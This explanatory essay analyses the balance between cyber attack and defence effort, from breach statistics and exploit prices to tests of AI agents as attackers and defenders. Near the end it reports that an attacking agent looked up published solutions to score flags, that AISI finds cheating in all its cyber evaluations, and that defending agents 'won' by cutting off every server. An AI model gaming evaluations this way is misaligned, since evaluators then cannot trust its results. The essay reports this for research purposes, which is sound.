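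A single organisation can find some software easy to update and other software hard. Bagnall describes colleagues who seem to spend all their working time planning upgrades to OpenStack, which runs cloud servers, while their own workstations update curl automatically. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the example of household devices and industrial machines that their owners rarely update or cannot easily modify. The only remedy is to replace them or keep attackers from reaching them.

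For ordinary software, a firm that lags behind does not need to search for flaws itself. At a search rate of 10 in the table, installing fixes within five weeks on average, rather than never, cuts the number of usable flaws from 91 to 10. Installing them at once removes only about 6 more.

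## Can the ratio be estimated from real breaches?

Every value of *R* so far comes from assumed efforts and an assumed formula. To measure *R* in real firms, a researcher would need to know the attack effort, the defence effort and whether a breach occurred, for each firm in each year. Researchers can often find out whether there was a breach and something about the defence, but hardly anyone except the attackers knows the attack effort.

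### The ideal regression

In the ratio form, the logarithm of the odds of a breach is a simple sum:

log[p/(1 − p)] = log(u/w) + m_A·log a − m_D·log d

A logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, would estimate the two exponents, m_A for attack and m_D for defence. The ratio form requires them to be equal, so the regression would also test scale invariance. One more unit of attack raises the log odds by m_A/a and one more unit of defence lowers them by m_D/d, which gives

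R = (m_A/m_D) × (d/a)

For the difference form, the researcher would use the efforts themselves instead of their logarithms, and *R* would be the coefficient on attack divided by the coefficient on defence.

A sample of a thousand firms would be enough to estimate each exponent to within about 0.15. This assumes that one firm in five suffers a breach each year, that each side's effort typically varies by a factor of about three in either direction, and that the two efforts vary independently.

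But the records must include failed attacks. Jia and colleagues explain that no estimate exists if one group of contestants wins every contest against another, because assuming the winners are even stronger always fits the data better. A list of breaches has this problem, since it contains only the attackers' victories. A researcher can avoid it by sampling firms instead of breaches and counting a year without a breach as a win for the defender. But then a firm that fought off a determined attacker looks the same as a firm that nobody attacked.

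### Why protection that works can look useless

Firms spend more on defence where the threat is greater, so leaving out attack effort biases the estimate as well as making it less precise. Suppose the ratio form holds with *m* = 1 and the attacker's gain, B, is always half the firm's loss, V. If both sides choose their spending freely, the breach probability is B/(B + V), which is one third for every firm.

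| Firm | Attacker's gain | Firm's loss | Attack | Defence | Breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45 | 90 | 10 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Large | 135 | 270 | 30 | 60 | 0.33 |

Defence lowers the breach probability in both firms. If the small firm spent 60 against the same attack of 10, its breach probability would fall to 0.14. If the large firm spent 20 against the same attack of 30, its breach probability would rise to 0.60. But a researcher who saw only the last two columns would find that firms with three times the defence are no safer.

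More generally, suppose attack effort is *b* per cent higher for every 1 per cent of extra defence. A regression that omits attack effort then estimates the exponent for defence as m(1 − b) instead of *m*. In the table *b* is 1, so the estimate is zero. If attackers' gains grow faster than firms' losses, *b* is above 1 and defence appears to make breaches more likely. For example, if the large firm's data were worth 270 to the attacker as well as to the firm, both sides would spend 67.5 and the breach probability would be 0.50. The firm with the bigger security budget would then suffer more breaches.

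Adding attack effort to the regression would not solve the problem in the table, because attack effort is always exactly half of defence effort, so their effects can't be separated. The researcher needs what economists call an instrument, something that changes one side's effort for reasons unconnected with the other side's. Government grants for security software might serve as an instrument for defence effort if they were awarded by lottery. An experimenter who sets both efforts, as in controlled tests with AI, does not need an instrument.

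Breaches also lead organisations to spend more on security. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, compared 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. In 2018 the organisations later attacked had an average of 2.43 security products, and the others had 2.46. By 2022 the averages were 6.51 and 5.11. Someone who had only the 2022 figures might conclude that having more security products makes a ransomware attack more likely.

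The gap in the number of products could be due to chance, but the attacked firms also had more kinds of protection, and that difference was statistically significant. The equal starting point does not show that the products are useless, since the bias example produces the same pattern with products that work.

### What other contests can teach

Researchers have fitted contest success functions to battles, civil wars, basketball games and laboratory contests, which have better records than breaches do. The review by Jia and colleagues mainly covers the methods and their problems, and gives no exponent that a security researcher could use.

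Even on a battlefield, nobody observes effort directly, so researchers have used the number of troops as a substitute in studies of battles and the number of casualties in studies of civil wars. Neither number measures morale, intelligence or logistics. Random errors in such a substitute push the estimated exponent towards zero. If the errors in the logarithm of effort vary as much as the true values do, the estimate is about half the real exponent. In hacking, the errors would be larger for attack than for defence. If they halved the estimate of m_A and left that of m_D unchanged, a researcher would report an *R* of 2 when the true value was 4.

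Each side's effort can also change during a contest in response to how it is going. In a study of American professional basketball, Jia left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. Jia also left out games after 31 March, when some teams already know whether they will reach the playoffs. A study of hacking would need a similar rule for firms that bring in emergency help during an attack, but few records show when the help arrived.

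Jia and colleagues also report that the ratio form, the logistic difference form and a similar difference form based on the normal distribution are practically indistinguishable in data. Two studies in the 1960s disagreed about which of the two difference forms fitted better, and a 1983 survey concluded that telling them apart would take an unrealistic amount of data.

In the running example, with an attack of 10 and defences of 30, 40 and 50, the ratio form gives breach probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.17, and a difference form with suitable coefficients gives 0.24, 0.20 and 0.16. A researcher would need roughly 15,000 firms with a defence of 30 to detect the difference between 0.25 and 0.24. If the researcher estimates separate coefficients for attack and defence, the two forms also give nearly the same *R* at ordinary levels of spending. But for firms that spend nothing on defence, the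 ratio form gives a breach probability of 1 and this difference form gives 0.40, so an estimate from typical firms is a poor guide to undefended ones.

### Do security measures reduce incidents?

The best evidence on the defender's side comes from Israel, where the Central Bureau of Statistics surveyed private firms with more than ten employees in 2020 and 2021. Firms had to answer, and 2,020 of the 2,500 did. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues studied the 993 firms that knew about a set of government security guidelines published in 2017. On average, these firms used 15 of the 20 security measures the survey asked about, and 46 per cent had handled a cyber attack in the previous 12 months.

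In a simple regression, firms with more measures had more incidents. The researchers then used the guidelines as an instrument, assuming that firms which had fully implemented them were more vigilant and had adopted their measures before the 12 months in question. With this correction and controls for size, industry and internet use, more measures were associated with fewer incidents.

The averages show how the method works. Firms that had fully implemented the guidelines used 15.8 measures and 42 per cent of them had incidents, compared with 14.7 measures and 49 per cent for the other firms. If the 1.1 extra measures caused the whole gap of 7 percentage points, each measure lowered the incident rate by about 6 points. That is a strong assumption, because vigilant firms may also train their staff better or hire better administrators. If such differences caused half the gap, each measure lowered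 the rate by only 3 points. With a sample of this size, the true gap could also be anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

For large firms that use cloud services and sell online, Gandal and colleagues estimate that adopting six basic measures, including two-factor authentication and regular updates, cuts the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent, which divides the odds by about 5.5. For a similar group of large firms, going from 13 measures to 18 cuts the chance from 81 to 58 per cent. This fits a difference form in which each extra measure divides the odds by about 1.25, or a ratio form with an exponent of about 3.5 on the number of measures. Two points cannot show which form is right, and neither figure gives the effect of each dollar spent, since one measure may cost far more than another.

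These estimates also differ from the marginal effect of defence because the survey counted attempts that a firm's staff had to deal with as well as successful breaches. Only about a tenth of the firms with incidents reported any harm. A firm could therefore become much better at stopping intruders without having fewer incidents to handle.

The other difference is that *R* compares the effects of attack and defence when the other side's effort stays fixed, while real attackers may respond to better protection. The survey estimate overstates the direct effect of the measures if attackers go elsewhere, because it includes the benefit of driving them away, and understates that effect if they try harder. A manager deciding whether to buy more protection may well want the combined effect of the measures and the attackers' response, but it is the wrong number to put into the formula for *R*.

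Gandal and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. One found that American hospitals with more security investment had more breaches. Another separated the investments by date and found that hospitals that invested before suffering a breach were less likely to suffer one later. The contrast suggests that timing explains much of the apparent harm from security investment.

*A New Approach to Quantifying, Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk* (Gandal, Riordan and Bublil, 2020) is a rare attempt to record the attacks as well. Its data cover attempted email attacks, incidents, precautions and known weaknesses at 990 small and medium-sized British firms, and come from Kovrr, a company that models cyber risk and employs Bublil. The results are correlations estimated without an instrumental variable, and the three researchers want to follow firms over time before drawing conclusions about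 causes. A count of emails is also a poor measure of effort, because one message written for a particular finance director may take more work than ten thousand copies of a standard one.

Insurers' records could help, because an insurer knows which customers made no claim and can ask every customer about their security. But at the time of that study only about a third of American companies had any cyber insurance, and the firms that buy it may face unusual risks. Claims would show how defence affects losses among insured firms, but not how much effort the attackers made.

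### Fitting a curve to spending and losses

*Calibration of the Gordon-Loeb Models for the Probability of Security Breaches* (Naldi and Flamini, 2017) proposes a way to estimate how productive security spending is in the Gordon–Loeb model. The method needs only the amounts spent on security and the losses from breaches over the same period. It chooses the parameters that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual losses.

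A firm could do this with its own accounts, which is a great advantage. But the Gordon–Loeb model holds the threat fixed, and real threats change. Suppose a firm with 250 at stake doubles its defence from 40 to 80 over several years while the attack on it doubles from 10 to 20. Its expected loss stays at 50 a year, and the fitted curve would wrongly suggest that security spending achieves nothing. Breaches are also rare, so one firm's losses would be zero in most years and very large in a few. The method would work better on many similar firms over a period too short for the threat to change much, although it could still estimate only the effect of defence.

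### Prices as a measure of attack effort

Attackers do not publish their budgets, but they buy some of their tools, such as zero days, in markets. Software companies also pay "bug bounties" to people who report flaws. If anyone can search for flaws and sell them, competition should push the price of a flaw towards the average cost of finding one. At a price of $200,000, $1 million of search would then find about five flaws.

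A price is therefore some evidence about *u*, the attacker's effectiveness in the race model, but not about *a*, the total that attackers spend. A bounty is even harder to interpret. If a company offers $50,000 for a flaw and nobody claims it, finding one may cost more than that, a researcher may have sold one to somebody who paid more, or nobody may have looked.

Changes in price are ambiguous too. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, cite a rising price for zero days, reported by the exploit broker Crowdfense, and the 97 zero days that Google observed in 2023, over 50 per cent more than the year before. They count both as signs that defenders are gaining, because attackers who could still use old flaws would not need to buy new ones. If better software had only made flaws more expensive to find, the price would have risen but attackers would have bought fewer. Since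 price and quantity rose together, demand must have grown. Defenders may have caused this by patching old flaws faster, or more attackers may have started buying.

Four years earlier, in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, Healey (2021) had treated a larger number of zero days as a possible sign that attackers were gaining, if each one also stayed usable for longer. The same count can therefore be evidence that either side is gaining. The lifespan of the flaws is more useful, because it should fall if defenders are improving but need not fall if attackers merely have more money.

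Criminals' profits are another clue. Healey cites an estimate that some common criminal businesses cost nearly $3,800 a month to run and could return up to $1 million. In an equilibrium of the ratio form with *m* = 1, an attacker's expected gain divided by its spending equals 1/(1 − p). A return of $1 million on $3,800 would mean that more than 99 per cent of attacks succeed. Even a tenth of that return would mean a success rate of 96 per cent.

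Neither figure is plausible, so these attackers are probably not choosing their effort freely. They may lack skilled people or fear arrest, or the $3,800 may leave out their own time. When both sides can adjust their spending, *R* equals V/B, so a researcher could estimate it from the stakes alone, without observing any effort. Large unexplained profits suggest that this estimate would be wrong, as it is when attackers cannot spend as much as they would like.

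### How long intruders stay

Records of breaches often say how long the intruder was inside before anyone noticed. Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, used such records to check a simulation they built for the US Navy at CNA, an American research organisation. In their model, a defender has *n* tools, and in each time step tool *i* detects the intruder with probability qᵢ/ω, where qᵢ is the quality of the tool and ω measures how hard the intruder's methods are to detect. The intruder stays hidden for that step only if every tool fails, which has probability

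(1 − q₁/ω) × (1 − q₂/ω) × … × (1 − qₙ/ω)

If this probability stays the same from step to step, short stays are the most common and longer ones are steadily rarer. Spey and Rogozinski compared this pattern with intrusions in the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of incidents. Of its 8,868 records at the time, 1,301 gave a duration of days or longer. They fitted separate curves to the durations recorded in days, weeks, months and years, because contributors tended to round to whole units. The curves explained 79 to 95 per cent of the variation.

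Fitting separate curves to stays recorded in different units gives a good fit but hides how greatly the difficulty of detection varies between intrusions. The curve for stays recorded in days implies a 25 per cent chance of detection per day, while the curve for those recorded in years implies 31 per cent per year. If every intruder faced a 25 per cent chance each day, only about one in 5,600 would last 30 days, yet more than 900 records give durations in months or years. The database also relies on volunteers and leaves out intruders nobody found.

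Spey and Rogozinski conclude that a successful intruder has to be several orders of magnitude better at hiding than the defender is at detecting. They consider an intruder who stays for two years on average, with one check every working day. The chance of detection per day must then be about 0.23 per cent, or 0.05 per cent for each of five tools. But these numbers depend on how often the tools check. With eight checks a day, the chance per check would be about an eighth as large for the same average stay. The ratio of skills therefore partly reflects the choice of time step, even though the length of the stay is measured.

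Durations are most useful for estimating how fast defenders find and remove intruders, which affects the attacker's gain *B* and so the deterrence threshold. They do not measure how likely an attacker is to get in, and Spey and Rogozinski did not match durations to either side's spending. If future records included the number of tools each victim used, researchers could at least test whether doubling the tools halves the intruder's stay, as it should under this model when each tool has a small chance of success.

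### Which side is gaining?

Healey and Jain have the more modest goal of finding trends across the whole internet in what attackers have to do, how vulnerable software is, and how much harm attacks cause. Healey told Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, that "trends are what matter, not specifics". An article in Lawfare makes the same point about inflation, where a policymaker who sees a sharp rise does not care whether the exact rate is 7.6 or 7.8 per cent.

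The trends in the first two areas favour defenders. According to the security company Mandiant, the time intruders spend inside a network before detection fell from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Healey had earlier suspected that much of this fall came from ransomware, because victims learn of the attack from the ransom demand, but Healey and Jain report that the fall remains after allowing for this. Veracode, which tests software, found that the share of programs without any of the most serious common flaws rose from 32 per cent in 2020 to 52 per cent in 2025.

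Harm has nevertheless grown. The research firm Cyentia found that a typical company was 3.7 times as likely to have an incident as in 2008, and that the median loss per incident was 15 times as large. The largest companies became a third less likely to have an incident, while small businesses became twice as likely. These figures predate 2026, when the number of publicly disclosed flaws roughly doubled.

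Incidents can become more common even as defence improves, if attack effort grows faster. Suppose a typical firm's yearly risk of an incident rose from 5 to 18.5 per cent. The odds then rose by a factor of 4.3, and in the ratio form with *m* = 1 the ratio of attack to defence rose by the same factor. If defence doubled over the period, attack grew more than eightfold. With *m* = 2, attack would have grown only about fourfold. We cannot tell from the trend which of these happened, because it combines the growth in effort with the effect of each unit of effort.

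Healey and Jain also warn that better defences may drive out weak attackers and leave "fewer but fiercer predators", which can make a successful policy look like a failure. Suppose two attackers, with efforts of 10 and 160, each attack a firm with a defence of 40. They succeed with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so half of all attacks succeed on average. If the firm raises its defence to 90 and the weaker attacker gives up, the stronger one succeeds with probability 0.64. The success rate per attack rises from 50 to 64 per cent, although the expected number of breaches falls from 1 to 0.64.

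Inflation is therefore an imperfect comparison, because everybody agrees that a rise in prices means more inflation, whereas some of these indicators could be read either way. The average time before attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023, according to Google. Healey and Jain take this as a sign that fast patching has forced attackers to hurry, but a firm that needs five weeks to install a fix is worse off.

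Even a clear trend in breaches would not be a trend in *R*. In the ratio form, *R* is d/a, so if attack effort has outgrown defence since 2008, a typical firm's *R* has fallen while breaches have become more common.

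## What do tests of AI attackers and defenders show?

Breach records rarely show how hard an attacker tried, but researchers who use AI agents as attackers can set the effort in advance with a token budget. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI models read and write, each about as long as a short word. Developers charge by the token, so effort measured in tokens can also be expressed in money.

### The return to attack effort

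The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average.

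OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts in its first test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain these differences. A model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate between about 0.1 and 0.6.

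AISI notes that the network in these tests had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests therefore measure the return to attack effort while defence stays fixed. This is only the numerator of the marginal effort ratio *R*, and measuring the denominator would require changing the defence.

In AISI's tests of seven earlier models on the same network, each tenfold increase in the token budget added about the same number of steps, so each extra token added less than the one before. The probability of a breach need not follow the same pattern, because an attacker who needs the whole network gains nothing from completing half the attack. A budget increase that moves the average attempt from step 10 to step 16 may leave that probability at zero, while the next increase of the same size may raise it a lot.

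By December, AISI had built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their misuse safeguards switched off, took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

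Every completed run succeeded, so about half would still have succeeded if AISI had stopped each one at the median cost. In the ratio form, a breach probability of one half means the two sides' weighted efforts are equal, whatever the exponent. The network's protection therefore matched about $168 of attack by GPT-6.2 Astra or $429 of attack by GPT-6 Astra, so a dollar spent on the newer model achieved about 2.6 times as much as a dollar spent on the older one.

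Breaking into a real company could cost far more. Zorz reports that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to alarms, and that a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, the same model failed on most of the medium and hard targets and all of the hardest ones.

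Comparing the networks The Last Ones and Zero Energy does not show the effect of defence, because the published results for the two come from different models. To measure that effect, AISI would have to run one model with the same budget against a network with and without the extra protection, and work out what that protection costs.

### Does the side with more tokens win?

AISI's April results led the writer Drew Breunig to compare security with proof of work, the system in which computers compete for cryptocurrency by using computing power. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argues that to harden a system, its owner must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them, and that "you win by paying more." Breunig put the cost of each Mythos attempt at $12,500 and stressed that the models were still making progress when their budgets ran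 out.

The AISI tests support only the attacker's half of this claim, because they had no defender. In the ratio form, a defender who spends slightly more than the attacker is safe only if the contest is highly decisive (*m* is large) and a token is equally effective for both sides. Breunig also calls the search a lottery, but in a lottery (the ratio form with *m* = 1) the side that spends more still loses often. The table gives the breach probability under different assumptions.

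| Defender's tokens per attacker token | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 5, attacker's tokens twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.12 |

The programmer antirez rejects the assumption of equal productivity, and expects that better models and earlier access to them will matter more than the amount of computing. Weak models that antirez tried on a known flaw in the OpenBSD operating system sometimes guessed at part of the problem but did not understand it. If a model cannot find a flaw, its rate of discovery in the race is zero and more tokens do not help. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy fit this view. So does progress on The Last Ones, where the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February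 2026.

Tokens also vary greatly in price. Breunig's estimate works out at $125 per million tokens, while the December runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2.30 per million. Part of that gap may be due to accounting, because developers usually charge much less for text a model rereads than for text it writes. Either way, a comparison of two token budgets is of little use without the names of the models.

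Defenders sometimes get the better model first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to makers of critical software. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, so attackers who depend on downloadable models are about that far behind. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

Breunig argues more convincingly that cheaper tokens will not make security cheaper, because the market value of an exploit, a working way to use a flaw, sets the price. In the simplest ratio form, the deterrence threshold likewise equals the attacker's gain, *B*. If tokens become ten times cheaper for everyone, a dollar buys ten times as much attack and defence, so the threshold stays the same in dollars.

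Security review beyond the deterrence threshold saves nothing, so Willison (2026) goes too far in reading Breunig's argument as a strong incentive to spend as much as possible on reviews.

### One scan, many attackers

A defender who removes a flaw stops every attacker who would have used it. Suppose ten attackers each spend 10 units looking for the same flaw, and the defender spends 40. If the attackers all run the same model and search in the same order, they achieve no more than one attacker would alone, and the chance of a breach is 10/50, or 0.20. If they search independently, their rates of discovery add up, and the chance that one of them finds the flaw before the defender is 100/140, or 0.71. AI tools repeat many, but not all, of each other's findings, so the true figure probably lies in between.

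Several defenders can also share one scan. Breunig expects companies that rely on the same open-source software to spend tokens on securing it, but points out that popular software is a more valuable target. Suppose ten firms each have 300 to lose and an attacker would gain 100 from each. If the firms spend what is best for the group, the breach probability is 1,000/4,000, or 0.25, the same as for a single firm. If each firm considers only its own losses, the probability rises to 1,000/1,300, or 0.77.

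Attackers often need to exploit several flaws in sequence, which also helps the defender. Suppose the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, and the attacker had one try at each step. A model that finishes 3 attempts in 10 would fail 3.7 per cent of the time at each step, and one that finishes 6 in 10 would fail 1.6 per cent of the time. If better protection raised the failure rate to 10 per cent per step, about 3 per cent of attacks would finish. Real attackers can try again or look for another route, so the benefit would be smaller.

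Chaining steps together makes a contest more decisive, but not by enough to support Breunig's claim. If each step follows the ratio form with *m* = 1, a chain of 32 steps behaves like a single contest with *m* of about 1.4 when the breach probability is near one half.

Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find, so their effort includes staff time as well as tokens. In a two-week exercise, AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams used AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers.

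Large software projects have nevertheless sped up their repairs. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. By early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The number of patches overstates the gain in defence because many users install patches late.

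### AI agents on both sides

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend in 23 live matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. Each match had two teams with identical vulnerable machines. One agent on each team defended the team's machine while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Defenders started with full control of their machine, while attackers knew only their target's network address.

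| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access to the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender also kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender also prevented every intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders succeeded significantly more often than attackers when they only had to repair one flaw. When they also had to keep services running, their success rate fell by more than half, to 4 percentage points below the attackers' rate. The gap was 13 points if they also had to prevent every intrusion, but neither gap was statistically significant.

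Balassone and colleagues present the study as a challenge to claims that AI favours attackers, but it has too little data to settle the question. With 46 teams, a 13-point gap is consistent with anything from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

The percentages also don't add up to 100, so they don't describe two sides of one contest. If every failed attack counts as a win for the defender, the breach probability of 0.28 means that defenders won 72 per cent of the time. Some of those wins were not due to the defence, because the attacker failed against a machine that nobody had repaired. The most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything and all services stayed up.

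### Changing the defence

A later experiment changed the defence and kept the attacker the same. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 an hour to attack two simulated networks and collect "flags", which stand for valuable data. The defending agents in the table also used Opus 4.6, and the costs are for the tokens those agents used.

| Defence | Flags lost, 6 machines | Cost | Flags lost, 30 machines | Cost |
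|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | – | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | $11 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | $2.81 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

On the larger network, one agent that controlled every machine achieved the same result as thirty separate agents, at a cost of $1.31 rather than $63. An agent that guarded one machine made little difference because the attacker had other, equally good ways in. Dollars spent are therefore a poor measure of defence effort here.

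The defending agents got perfect scores on the larger network by blocking connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. They lost no points for this because the experiment scored only the flags, but a real company could not do it for long. The 2025 matches suggest that many of these successes would disappear if the agents had to keep the services running.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic networks from a company that runs military and government exercises. Their results look impressive at first:

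- On a business network, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes without a defender, and 6 in 12 hours 9 minutes against Opus 4.6.
- On a network of two linked organisations, the attacker took over 16 machines without a defender and none against Opus 4.6.

If the first comparison is reliable, the defender made the attacker work almost three times as long and still lost. Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success would measure that extra effort. But in another run without a defender, the attacker also took over only 6 machines, after some of the workstations crashed, so the fall from 11 to 6 may be partly due to chance. A smaller defending model had no effect on the number of machines lost.

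In the second comparison, the attacker had much more time when there was no defender. It took over all 16 undefended machines in about 48 hours over several sessions, while its session against Opus 4.6 ended after less than seven hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, it took over only three machines. A comparison at similar levels of effort would be closer to three machines without a defender and none with one.

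The smaller model also lost no machines on this network, although it put many of its protections in the wrong place. Most of the protection came from strong passwords and limits on repeated logins that were already in place before it started. In the formula, that protection belongs in the defender's head start, not in its effort *d*.

Researchers also need to check how an agent succeeded. In a separate test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacking agent collected 19 of 27 flags, but only 14 counted because it had looked up published solutions for the other five. AISI reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

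### Measuring R with agents

None of these experiments varied both sides' budgets, which is necessary to measure *R*. Three combinations of budgets would be enough. Suppose $100 of attack against $100 of defence succeeds half the time. If raising the attack to $200 increased the breach probability to 0.67, and raising the defence to $200 instead reduced it to 0.33, the two changes would be equal in size and *R* would be about 1.

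The experiment would need many runs because *R* is a ratio of two small differences. Even 300 runs of each combination, costing about $240,000 in total, would leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. Larger gaps between the budgets would reduce the number of runs needed, but the marginal effects calculated from the results would then depend more on the choice of formula.

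A fourth combination, $200 against $200, would test scale invariance. The ratio form predicts the same breach probability as at $100 against $100, while a race with a deadline predicts a higher one. The rules would have to require defenders to keep their services running, because otherwise they could win every run by disconnecting the network.
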